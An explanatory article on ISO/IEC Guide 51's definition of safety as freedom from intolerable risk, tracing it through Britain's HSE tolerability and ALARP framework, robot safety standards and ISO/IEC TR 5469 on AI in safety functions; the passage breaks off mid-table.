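# Safety as freedom from intolerable risk: ISO/IEC Guide 51 and its use for AI

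## What ISO/IEC Guide 51 means by safety

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is a fifteen-page set of instructions on safety for people who write international standards. Its publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies whose committees write technical standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under this definition, a safe product still carries risk, but no more than society will tolerate. Committees have since applied the same reasoning in standards for robots and AI systems, and the argument over the most capable AI models centres on a similar question about how much risk is acceptable.

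Guide 51 is for committees that write safety standards. A manufacturer certifies its helmets against a helmet standard, not against Guide 51, which is for the committee that writes the helmet standard. The guide contains both requirements and advice. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), a supplement to Guide 51 on people working alongside autonomous machines, explains that in IEC guides "shall" marks a requirement for every IEC committee in the field and "should" marks guidance that a committee may decline. Most of Guide 51 uses "should". One of the exceptions is the order in which to reduce risk, discussed below.

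### Three editions

The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), took its definition of safety from an older ISO/IEC vocabulary. The second edition, *Safety aspects* (1999), shortened the definition, and the third reworded it.

| | 1990 | 1999 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" |
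| Harm | Physical injury, damage to health or property | Adds damage to the environment | Drops the word "physical" before "injury" |
| Name for the limit | "Acceptable risk" | "Tolerable risk" | "Tolerable risk" |
| Who wrote it | ISO's and IEC's advisory groups on safety | A joint ISO/IEC advisory group on safety | A joint group of ISO's consumer policy committee and IEC's safety committee |

The meaning of safety changed little between the 1999 and 2014 editions. The 1999 text defined safety as freedom from "unacceptable" risk but called the target "tolerable" risk, and left readers to assume that the two words matched. The 2014 text uses "tolerable" for both and adds a note that "tolerable" and "acceptable" are synonyms in the Guide. The American National Standards Institute's notice *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014) lists the changes as more detail on risk reduction,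 updated terminology and more attention to children, older people and people with disabilities.

The 1990 introduction drew a useful explicit distinction, since dropped, between evaluating risk and judging safety. Evaluating risk meant working out how probable and how severe the harm is, and was "an empirical scientific activity". Judging safety meant deciding whether that risk is acceptable, which depended on the society concerned and on whether better design or manufacturing could help. The 1999 procedure still gave this judgement its own line, but the 2014 edition puts it on the same line as the estimate, under the words "estimate and evaluate". The logic is the same, but a reader of the current edition can more easily miss that deciding whether something is safe requires a value judgement as well as a measurement of risk.

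ISO/IEC put the 2014 text under periodical review on 15 October 2024, but no public draft of a fourth edition has followed. In August 2026 ANSI's web store still listed it as the most recent edition, with no amendments. The IEC supplement of February 2026 cites the 2014 text as a binding reference. Guide 78, a companion document on drafting machinery standards, is further along, since its revision began on 2 April 2026, according to *Safety of machinery*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

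### The definition, part by part

The 2014 definition of safety depends on several other definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the turning cutters in a household paper shredder. A hazardous situation exists when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, as when a toddler stands next to the running shredder. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the toddler pushing a hand into the slot.

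Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Guide 51 breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the shredder, these are how often children are near it while it runs, how often a hand goes in, and whether anyone can pull the hand out or cut the power in time. A designer can work on each element separately. A motor that switches itself off when idle reduces exposure, a narrower slot makes the event rarer, and cutters that reverse at once when they meet resistance limit the injury.

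The Guide gives no formula for the "combination" of probability and severity. The obvious reading is to multiply them, which gives an expected amount of harm. A one-in-a-million chance of an injury then counts the same as the certainty of another injury a millionth as bad. A committee could equally use a grid that ranks any possible death above any number of bruises. The choice of method matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, though it hardly matters for shredders.

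Residual risk is the risk that remains after the designer and user have taken risk reduction measures. Tolerable risk is the level of risk "that is accepted in a given context", based on society's current values. A product is safe if its residual risk does not exceed the tolerable level. The definition of tolerable risk does not specify who accepts the risk.

### Protective helmets

ISO/IEC Guide 51 has a separate clause on the word "safe" because the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards, which no product can deliver. The guide says committees should avoid "safety" and "safe" as adjectives where they add no information, and name the objective instead. For example, they should write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", since a helmet can't protect its wearer from every impact.

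The working group seems to have applied the advice to its own examples. The recommended term for a floor changed from "non-slip floor-covering" in 1999 to "slip resistant" in 2014, presumably because "non-slip" implies a guarantee, as "safe" does.

However, the clause explains "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", a weakness because this is narrower than the formal definition of safety. It excludes hazards that nobody has recognised. Read literally, it also excludes a disaster that is possible but unlikely, whereas the formal definition would count its severity.

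### The procedure

A committee first has to decide who will assess the risk. For known hazards of a specific product, the committee can do the assessment itself and write the result into the standard. Otherwise it leaves the assessment to the manufacturer, who follows a general method such as ISO 12100 for machines or ISO 14971 for medical devices. In both cases, the procedure recommended in clause 6.1 has five steps.

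The first step is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and anyone else the product affects. For the shredder, this includes the toddler as well as the adult who buys it.

The next step is to identify the intended use and the *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that "readily predictable human behaviour" can bring about. The person's motive doesn't matter. For example, a toddler may foreseeably put fingers in a shredder's slot, and the supplier must address this even if the manual says the shredder is for paper only. ISO/IEC concedes that many suppliers may feel their customers use products wrongly, but says the design process should still take known, predictable behaviour into account.

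The third step is to identify every hazard at every stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal. This includes hazards that don't arise in normal operation, such as those a user faces when opening the machine to clear a jam.

The fourth step is to estimate the risk to each affected group and evaluate it, which means deciding whether it exceeds the tolerable level. One permitted way to do this is to compare the product with similar ones. This is convenient but slightly dangerous, because an unsafe product can pass if the similar products are also unsafe.

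Finally, if the risk is not tolerable, the designer reduces it and repeats the process until it is. Repeating the process also helps catch new risks, since a measure against one risk can create another, and committees should take care that the new one is not itself intolerable. For example, if the narrower slot jams every ten minutes, users will spend more time with their hands near the cutters, and the designer has to assess that risk as well.

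### Design first, warnings last

The procedure says when to stop reducing risk. The *three-step method* says what to try first:

1. inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the product itself;
2. guards and protective devices;
3. information for users.

In the 1999 edition this order was a "should". In 2014 it became a "shall".

Guide 51 ranks design first because protection that comes from the product's own characteristics is likely to keep working. Even a well-designed guard can fail, or a user can defeat it, and a warning works only if someone reads it and obeys it every time. The shredder's narrow slot protects a child even if the child cannot read and the parents threw away the manual. A switch that cuts the motor when someone lifts the lid protects almost as well, until it breaks or someone tapes it down. A label saying "keep away from children"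 mainly protects children whose parents were already careful. The guide bases this ranking on experience and cites no figures, but there is little obvious reason to doubt it.

The lower steps in the ranking still apply when design is not enough. If design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, guards "shall" be used, possibly with extra equipment such as an emergency stop. Information must never replace safe design or guards. Users also add their own measures, such as training, supervision and protective equipment. The 1999 ISO/IEC text put these in no fixed order because the right order depends on the application. User measures are also more dependable at work than at home, because an employer can require workers to wear goggles but a shredder company cannot require anything of a family.

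ISO 12100 gives machine designers a method for applying these ideas. The published edition dates from 2010, and a revision is under way, with ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) as its first draft. In the draft, the designer first defines the machine's limits, meaning its uses, the space it needs and its working life. The designer then identifies hazards, with the help of example lists in an annex, and estimates and evaluates each risk. Each of the three steps of risk reduction then has its own long subclause. The one on design covers the shape of parts, the choice of technology, stability, ergonomics, and the placing of maintenance points outside danger zones. The one on safeguards covers fixed guards, guards that stop the machine when someone opens them, and devices such as the two-hand control, which keeps both of the operator's hands busy while the machine moves but protects only the operator.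 The last covers signals, markings and the instruction handbook.

The definitions themselves set the order. The draft reserves safeguarding for hazards that design "cannot reasonably" eliminate and risks that it cannot sufficiently reduce, so using a guard implies that design was not enough. Robot standards use the same method. Unlike Guide 51, ISO 12100 covers only harm to people, not harm to property or the environment.

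### What the Guide leaves open

Guide 51 specifies the order in which risk reduction measures should be considered, but not how much risk is tolerable. It sets no tolerable probability of death, injury or any other harm. It advises standards committees to write requirements as measurable performance, but its example, the stopping distance of a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, gives the distance only as "x metres".

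Nor does it name anyone to fill in the x. Clause 6.1 settles who carries out an assessment, which is a different matter from who sets the level that the assessment compares against. What committees get instead is a list of four things by which tolerable risk "can be determined":

- the current values of society;
- the best balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable;
- the demands that the product has to meet;
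- factors such as suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness.

These considerations can easily conflict. Parents may hold that a shredder should never be able to cut off a child's finger. A slot narrow enough to guarantee this may be achievable, but the machine would then be unable to shred a stapled report, which is what people bought it for. A sensor that solves both problems may double the price. The list has no ranking and no rule for trading one item against another. It is also unclear how the list fits the definition, which mentions only society's values. Perhaps cost is already part of those values, or perhaps it is a separate consideration that can outweigh them. A manufacturer and an injured customer would read this differently, and the text supports both readings.

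The 1999 wording was a little more helpful here. It described a single balance between absolute safety and the demands a product must meet, and it counted "benefit to the user" among the factors, which the 2014 list leaves out.

The level of risk a committee sets as tolerable is temporary. ISO/IEC calls for reviewing it, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible. A shredder that was safe ten years ago can therefore stop being safe because a cheap sensor has come on the market, even if neither the machine nor the number of injuries has changed. The tolerable level can also shift with society's values, and the definition allows it to become either stricter or looser.

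Accidents can show that a risk is too high, but their absence is only weak evidence that the risk is tolerable. Under Guide 51, committees should gather accident data, but few accidents, mild injuries or no history of incidents do "not necessarily imply a low risk". The product may be new, the harmful event may be rare, or nobody may have kept count.

Leaving "tolerable risk" open to interpretation can cause trouble, as became clear when the term entered a standard with legal weight. In Europe, designers who follow ISO 12100 are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of machinery law. The 2010 edition did not define "tolerable risk". The 2024 draft added Guide 51's definition and a note of its own. According to the note, tolerable risk "usually" means the point at which further feasible measures or spending would no longer reduce the risk significantly, which is much stricter than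 anything in the Guide.

IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026) reports that the first draft failed at the European level and the second at both the European and the international level. Tolerable risk was one of two points still in dispute after the second vote (the other concerned guards for moving transmission parts). According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, the French labour ministry objected that the draft's new flowchart lets a designer use tolerable risk to bypass the risk reduction that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires. The third draft, of summer 2026, defines tolerable risk as "at a minimum in accordance with legal requirements", but the committee kept the flowchart. Voting closed on 15 September 2026, according to the Italian compliance site Certifico, which warned that the regulation, applicable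 from 20 January 2027, could take effect without a basic machinery standard to support it.

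## How Britain put numbers on tolerable risk

British regulators first published figures for tolerable risk in 1988, two years before the first edition of Guide 51. A public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, prompted them to do so. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public did not yet have enough information to judge.

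The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which was written for the general public. Many experts thought the subject too difficult for most people, and some openly said that discussing it would only provoke needless objections. HSE went ahead, invited comments and published all of them. A second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes into a station at Hinkley Point, examined the text closely, and HSE then revised it in 1992. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework from nuclear plants to every hazard HSE regulates.

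### Three regions

The framework sorts risks into three regions. HSE would rule out an *unacceptable* risk whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A *broadly acceptable* risk is about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. The *tolerable* region lies between these two. People put up with a risk there for the sake of a benefit such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that someone has assessed the risk properly, reviews it from time to time, and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

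HSE built this from three criteria that regulators elsewhere had often used singly:

- An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which in practice means a maximum risk that nobody may exceed.
- A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents.
- A technology criterion asks for state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances.

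Each of the three criteria has problems when used alone. Equity can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Utility sets no upper limit on risk, so it could leave a few workers in serious danger because protecting them costs too much. Technology would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicines factories. In the combined framework, equity sets the upper limit on risk, utility guides most decisions below that limit, and technology supplements both throughout.

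### Where the limits came from

| Chance per year | What it applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Death of a worker: the most that is tolerable | Roughly the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Death of a member of the public: the most that is tolerable | One tenth of the workers' limit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Death of a worker or member of the public: broadly acceptable below this | Very small next to the ordinary risks of life |
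| 1 in 5,000 | One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more: the most that is tolerable | The risk that ministers accepted at Canvey Island |

The first three are limits on *individual risk*, the chance per year that an activity kills a particular exposed person. To set the workers' limit, HSE looked at the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as coal-face mining, roofing and offshore oil work. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a risk above 1 in 1,000. The limit therefore reflects what British workers put up with at the time, without showing that they should have had to.

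HSE gave even less justification for the public limit. It thought it "clear" that the public should face at most a tenth of the workers' maximum, and added that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. A stricter limit for people who haven't chosen the risk makes sense, but HSE gave no reason for making it ten times stricter rather than five or fifty. It supported the broadly acceptable level of one in a million by pointing out that this is about the chance of being electrocuted at home, which worries almost nobody.

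Barnes wanted a stricter limit for Hinkley Point of 1 in 100,000 for any member of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve it. Cost also affects where the limit is set. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the individual risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, because refusing permission for houses is far cheaper than altering a plant that people already live near.

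HSE rejected another of Barnes's proposals, a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the *average* risk to a plant's workers, because an operator could meet it by counting more people who never go near the radiation. A company could similarly reduce the risk to each individual by replacing its staff often, so that each person is exposed only briefly. To prevent this, HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site.

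### Canvey Island

Individual risk can be low even where a disaster is possible. In HSE's example of a supermarket near a chemical plant, each shopper is there so briefly that their own risk is tiny, but the shop is always full, so a major accident would kill many people at once. *Societal risk* measures this danger as the chance per year that a single event kills many people.

The societal limit came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied the danger that a cluster of industrial installations posed to nearby residents. Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit is unusual in that it came from elected politicians' judgment about a real place.

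It is not entirely clear what level of risk was accepted at Canvey. In 1992 HSE described the limit drawn from Canvey as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident killing 500 people. By 2001 it was giving the same frequency for an accident killing 50. Regulators extend such a limit to other sizes of accident with an *F-N curve*, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. On the curve that HSE's advisers used, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. The 1992 limit would therefore allow a 1 in 500 chance per year of an accident killing 50 people, so the 2001 limit is ten times stricter. HSE cited Canvey again when it presented the new figure, but gave no reason for the change.

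HSE also warned that the limit, which was based on a single site, might not suit very different disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, described the limit as the only societal risk criterion adopted in the UK. The guidance also told inspectors not to enforce reductions where the risk was purely societal.

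It is also hard to know whether a plant meets a limit. In 1988 HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year, but said it could be as high as 1 in 100,000 once factors it could not quantify were allowed for. HSE warned against taking such figures literally. It was especially wary of software, and in 1992 it thought no one could justify claiming better than one failure in 10,000 demands.

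### What "reasonably practicable" costs

Even when a risk is below the limit, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The phrase takes its meaning from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal called it "a narrower term than 'physically possible'" (quoted in guidance from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, 2019). The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and give the sacrifice less weight the greater the risk. The owner may decline a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice.

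Suppose that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing each of 100 people, and that a new shut-off valve would halve this for 20 years. The number of deaths the valve can be expected to prevent is

100 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.1.

In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, about £10 on average to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and is not the price of anyone's life. The valve removes five times that chance for each person every year, so its benefit is worth £50 per person per year, or £100,000 for 100 people over 20 years.

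In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a valve costing £150,000 would fail. Under the Edwards test it probably passes, because the cost has to be *grossly* out of proportion. Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed a ratio. The usual rules of thumb go back to the Sizewell B inquiry, where, according to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the current guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the former HSE chief John Locke suggested these factors:

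| Who is at risk | Suggested factor | Most the company would have to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Up to 3 | £300,000 |
| Public, low risk | About 2 | £200,000 |
| Public, high risk | About 10 | £1,000,000 |

If the 100 people are workers, their risk is a tenth of the maximum, and the company could refuse to pay more than £300,000. If they live next door, the same risk of 1 in 10,000 is at the public limit, so the factor of ten applies. The company would then have to install a £500,000 valve that it could refuse to install for workers. If the neighbours' risk were any higher, it would be intolerable, and the company could no longer cite cost as a reason not to reduce it.

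These figures are rough. Under its 2001 conventions, HSE discounted future benefits by 6% a year but also raised their value by 4% a year as incomes grew, which brings the £100,000 down to about £82,000. If the deaths were from cancer, HSE would have doubled the value of preventing them. The benefits should also include any injuries and clean-up costs avoided. The company must subtract any savings from avoided lost production from the cost of the valve, but whether it can afford the valve is irrelevant.

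Most decisions are made without this calculation. HSE starts from established good practice, and under its guidance a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision or undermine existing standards. For example, if good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard stays on even if the machine runs only briefly.

The nuclear industry has complained that the test makes everyone too cautious. Many of those consulted by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a review commissioned by the British government, wanted a fresh look at how regulators and companies apply ALARP. They said that disputes over "reasonably practicable" encourage risk aversion and add cost and delay. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the taskforce's final report that November called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national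 standard for tolerable risk. The magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* says the government is taking forward all of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Guide 51 leaves open who sets the level of tolerable risk, and the reforms would settle that for Britain's nuclear industry.

### Tolerable but not acceptable

Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. HSE had rejected this in 1992, writing that "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." In HSE's usage, people accept a risk when they take it pretty well as it is, and tolerate it when they live with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible.

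The workers in the example face a risk of 1 in 10,000, well under HSE's limit for workers. If a standards committee took that limit as the tolerable level, Guide 51's procedure would stop there, and the company would not have to fit the £100,000 valve. Under HSE's reading, the plant may operate, but the company must still fit the valve.

In its current nuclear guidance, ONR tells its inspectors that the duty to reduce risk applies whether or not the risk is tolerable. A company may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk. If a company skips a cheap precaution, it may be breaking the law even when its risk is broadly acceptable, although ONR would be unlikely to spend much time on the case.

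A committee can reach HSE's result using Guide 51's vocabulary by defining tolerable risk as the risk that remains after all reasonable measures. The 2024 draft of ISO 12100 came close to this. But the Guide also allows a committee to pick a fixed number and let designers stop reducing risk once they reach it. The French labour ministry saw much the same gap in the ISO 12100 flowchart.

### Limits used as targets

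Published numbers for tolerable risk are easy to misuse. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) drew on their experience as safety consultants to describe how companies misuse them. Their main example is layer of protection analysis, a fairly simple method that engineers often use to decide how reliable an automatic safety system must be.

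Individual risk is each person's chance of dying, which does not depend on how many others are nearby, whereas societal risk grows with the size of the group. It is therefore a mistake to reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. A company that makes this mistake may buy an expensive safety system it does not need.

An individual limit covers all the hazards a person faces, so a company makes the opposite mistake if it uses the whole limit for one accident scenario. A worker exposed to 20 scenarios, each with a risk just under 1 in 1,000 a year, would face a total risk of about 1 in 50 a year. Stanley and colleagues would keep targets and propose better ones. The subject is easy to get wrong, and even they summarise ALARP as requiring measures "if cost effective", which is weaker than the gross disproportion test.

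HSE called its numbers for tolerable risk "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and said in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite". One reason was that public concern about a hazard often matters more than the individual risk. The other was that HSE had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, roughly a twentieth of the 1 in 1,000 maximum. A construction firm that treated the maximum as its target could meet it and still be far more dangerous than its competitors. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says that the 2001 document is a guide to HSE's own decisions, "not a guide to making a risk assessment".

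These caveats are reasonable, but companies have some excuse for ignoring them, because HSE's guidelines can be hard to tell apart from rules. In the experience of Stanley and colleagues, a major-hazard site that sets its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's.

### The link to Guide 51

HSE's work could have influenced Guide 51, since HSE made "tolerable" its key word in 1988 and the Guide adopted it only in its 1999 edition. The dates don't prove that it did. HSE listed no ISO or IEC guide among its references in 1992. If Guide 51 did take the word from Britain, it did so without the distinction that HSE had attached to it.

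The British approach has firmer connections to the standards drafted under Guide 51. In 2001 HSE named ISO and IEC standards among the sources of good practice it would consider, so a standard drafted under the Guide can help determine what a British employer has to do. IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on functions such as an automatic stop working correctly), also has an annex on ALARP.

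## How robot standards and ISO/IEC TR 5469 apply the method

Robot standards committees have supplied some of the figures that Guide 51 does not give. The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, and ISO published new editions of both its parts in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for *integrators*, the companies that fit a robot with a gripper and install it in a workplace. The scope of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) follows the three-step method, since it covers inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use.

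*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 editions with those of 2011. Part 1 used to have its own list of what a risk assessment must consider, but the 2025 edition instead requires manufacturers to follow ISO 12100:2010. That standard doesn't define tolerable risk, so robot manufacturers have no definition to work from.

The rules for robots that share space with people were published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, and most of them are now in Part 2. The two methods most relevant here are *speed and separation monitoring*, which prevents contact by slowing or stopping the robot when someone comes near, and *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but limits its force and pressure. The formula for the separation distance is in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits, which cover 29 body regions, are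 in an advisory annex, but integrators must now measure the forces and pressures of any contact.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless when carrying a box of paper tissues may be harmful when carrying a hot metal bolt (both loads are ISO's examples). Guide 51 advises against the term "safety helmet" for a similar reason, since both terms imply more than the product alone can provide.

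### One robot arm, three steps

Suppose that a robot arm passes parts to a worker at a bench, with no fence between them.

The integrator starts with design. The arm can have rounded edges, soft surfaces and broad contact areas, and the layout can remove any place where the arm could trap a hand against the bench. ISO treats trapping (*quasi-static contact*) separately from a blow that leaves the person free to recoil (*transient contact*). The integrator can also choose a weak, slow arm. ISO's Class I is for arms that weigh at most 10 kg, move at no more than 250 mm per second and exert at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

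The 50-newton limit applies to the robot, and separate limits apply to each part of the body. Hartmann and colleagues describe the original body limits in ISO/TS 15066 as pain thresholds. Guide 51's definition of harm does not mention pain, so a limit set where pain begins is probably stricter than one that only prevents injury.

Good design also makes the second step easier. Engineers rate a protective function's dependability by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours, and at SIL 1 about once in 100,000. In 2011 ISO required SIL 2 or its equivalent for all robots. It now accepts SIL 1 for Class I robots, because a failure matters less when the arm can do little harm.

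But a Class I arm is too slow for many jobs. If the integrator needs one that moves at 1 metre per second, design is no longer enough, and the second step might be a laser scanner that stops the arm when the worker comes too close. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified version of the formula for the minimum safe distance. The usual figure for the worker's walking speed is 1.6 metres per second, from another machinery standard, ISO 13855. In this example, the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake.

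| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The worker walks while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| The arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The arm moves while braking, at half its speed on average | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Allowance for the worker's reach | assumed | 0.85 |
| Allowance for error in locating the worker | assumed | 0.05 |
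| **Total** | | **2.00** |

The arm must therefore begin stopping when the worker is 2 metres away. Most of this distance comes from the worker's movement and reach, and only 0.3 metres from the arm's travel. Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second, with the same brakes, reduces the distance to about 1.26 metres, mainly because the arm stops sooner.

The arm can slow down before it stops, because stopping whenever someone walks past would waste a lot of time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a set-up in which the scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The arm's speed falls steadily from full at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. With those edges at 3 metres and 2 metres, the arm would run at half speed when the worker is 2.5 metres away.

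Guide 51 gives its example stopping distance only as "x metres". Here x is 2, but that figure depends on a judgement about which behaviour to plan for. A worker running at 3 metres per second with a hand stretched out would require a distance of 2.7 metres, so at 2 metres they could touch the arm before it stops. Planning for runners would make every cell larger or slower. The method can also be too cautious. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes standard monitoring as over-reactive and proposes using the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they will come.

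The formula also requires a known stopping time, which is hard to supply for a humanoid robot. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The feasibility study could only use the longest stopping time measured, and it presents the resulting distance as an estimate rather than a certified value.

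The last step is to provide information. The handbook for a cell like this one must include the stopping distances and the number of people the system can monitor. If the application allows contact, the handbook must also include the contact areas and force limits. The employer can then see which risks remain, but this information won't prevent a worker from leaning in to pick up a dropped screw.

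CEN's *Robotics* (2025) is the European standards committee's unmodified version of Part 2. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, integrators who follow it can be presumed to comply with the Machinery Directive. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, so any presumption under the directive will not last long.

### Robots outside factories

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited and where the people near the robot are working adults. A robot that steadies an elderly man as he gets out of a chair has to touch him, so a fence cannot protect him, and the robot's designers cannot assume he has been trained. ISO 13482 is the standard for such *service robots*. Its current edition, from 2014, also covers robots that carry people.

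ISO's draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has for most hazards separate subclauses on safe design, safeguarding and information for use. One of the hazards is "autonomous decisions and actions". Service robots work without fences or trained operators, so safety depends more on design. For example, the draft has a category of *low-power wearable robot*, which the wearer can overpower. A motorised knee brace of this kind would not need a sensor to detect that its wearer is resisting.

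The draft also warns that anyone who uses figures from standards such as ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres per second, must consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A distance that suits a factory worker may be wrong for a child who runs towards the robot.

The revision removes the requirements for robots that carry people. ISO is also drafting a common standard for industrial and service robots, which excludes transporting or lifting people too. Manufacturers of robotic carriers will therefore need another source of safety requirements once the new edition replaces the old one. ISO registered the new edition's final draft for approval on 24 July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026.

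Guide 51 mostly treats the user as someone to protect. IEC Guide 127, its 2026 supplement, advises committees on protection that people, machines and the working environment provide together. In the robot cell, this might be a tag on the worker's vest that signals the worker's position to the arm, though the tag only helps if the worker wears the vest. The supplement mainly expands the second step, and it can also include safeguards that the user provides. It doesn't change the order of the three steps.

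### When the safety function contains AI

The scanner, controller and brakes in the robot cell together perform a *safety function* by bringing the arm to a safe state when someone comes near. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, deals with two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out or break, and engineers can estimate how often these occur. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong stopping time in the software, and engineers can remove them only by changing the design or the way the system is made or used.

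Engineers normally prevent systematic failures by writing a precise specification and checking each stage of the work against it. This is difficult with machine learning. A neural network that recognises people in camera images learns from examples rather than from an exact definition of a person. The examples may include thousands of people standing upright and almost none kneeling under a bench. The network can then do very well on average but miss a kneeling person, who is most at risk from the robot arm.

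ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is about this problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. At the time, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI only in relation to the second step, guards and protective devices. This includes AI inside a safety function, AI tools for developing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The report offers no method for using AI in the first step, inherently safe design, which Guide 51 ranks highest, or in the third, information for users. For example, it gives no guidance on training a robot arm's control software to move the arm gently so that it needs less guarding, or on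 using a chatbot to explain the remaining risks to users.

TR 5469 also differs from Guide 51 in basing tolerable risk on "the current state of the art" instead of society's current values. The tolerable level then depends on what engineers can achieve rather than what people will accept, much as it would under HSE's technology criterion alone.

The change can lower the tolerable level of risk as technology improves, even if nobody objected to the old level. It can also raise the level, which is more worrying with a young technology. If the best available network fails to detect one person in a thousand, a developer could argue that this is the state of the art and therefore tolerable. Under Guide 51, society could still reject that risk. The drafters give no reason for the change, and the sentence is in an overview rather than among the formal definitions, so it may only be imprecise wording.

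### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives an example scheme that classifies AI by what it does (its *usage level*) and by how well engineers can check it. The table applies the usage levels to the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | A network that spots a person and stops the arm |
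| A2 | In the safety system, but cannot make those decisions | A program that checks the scanner for faults |
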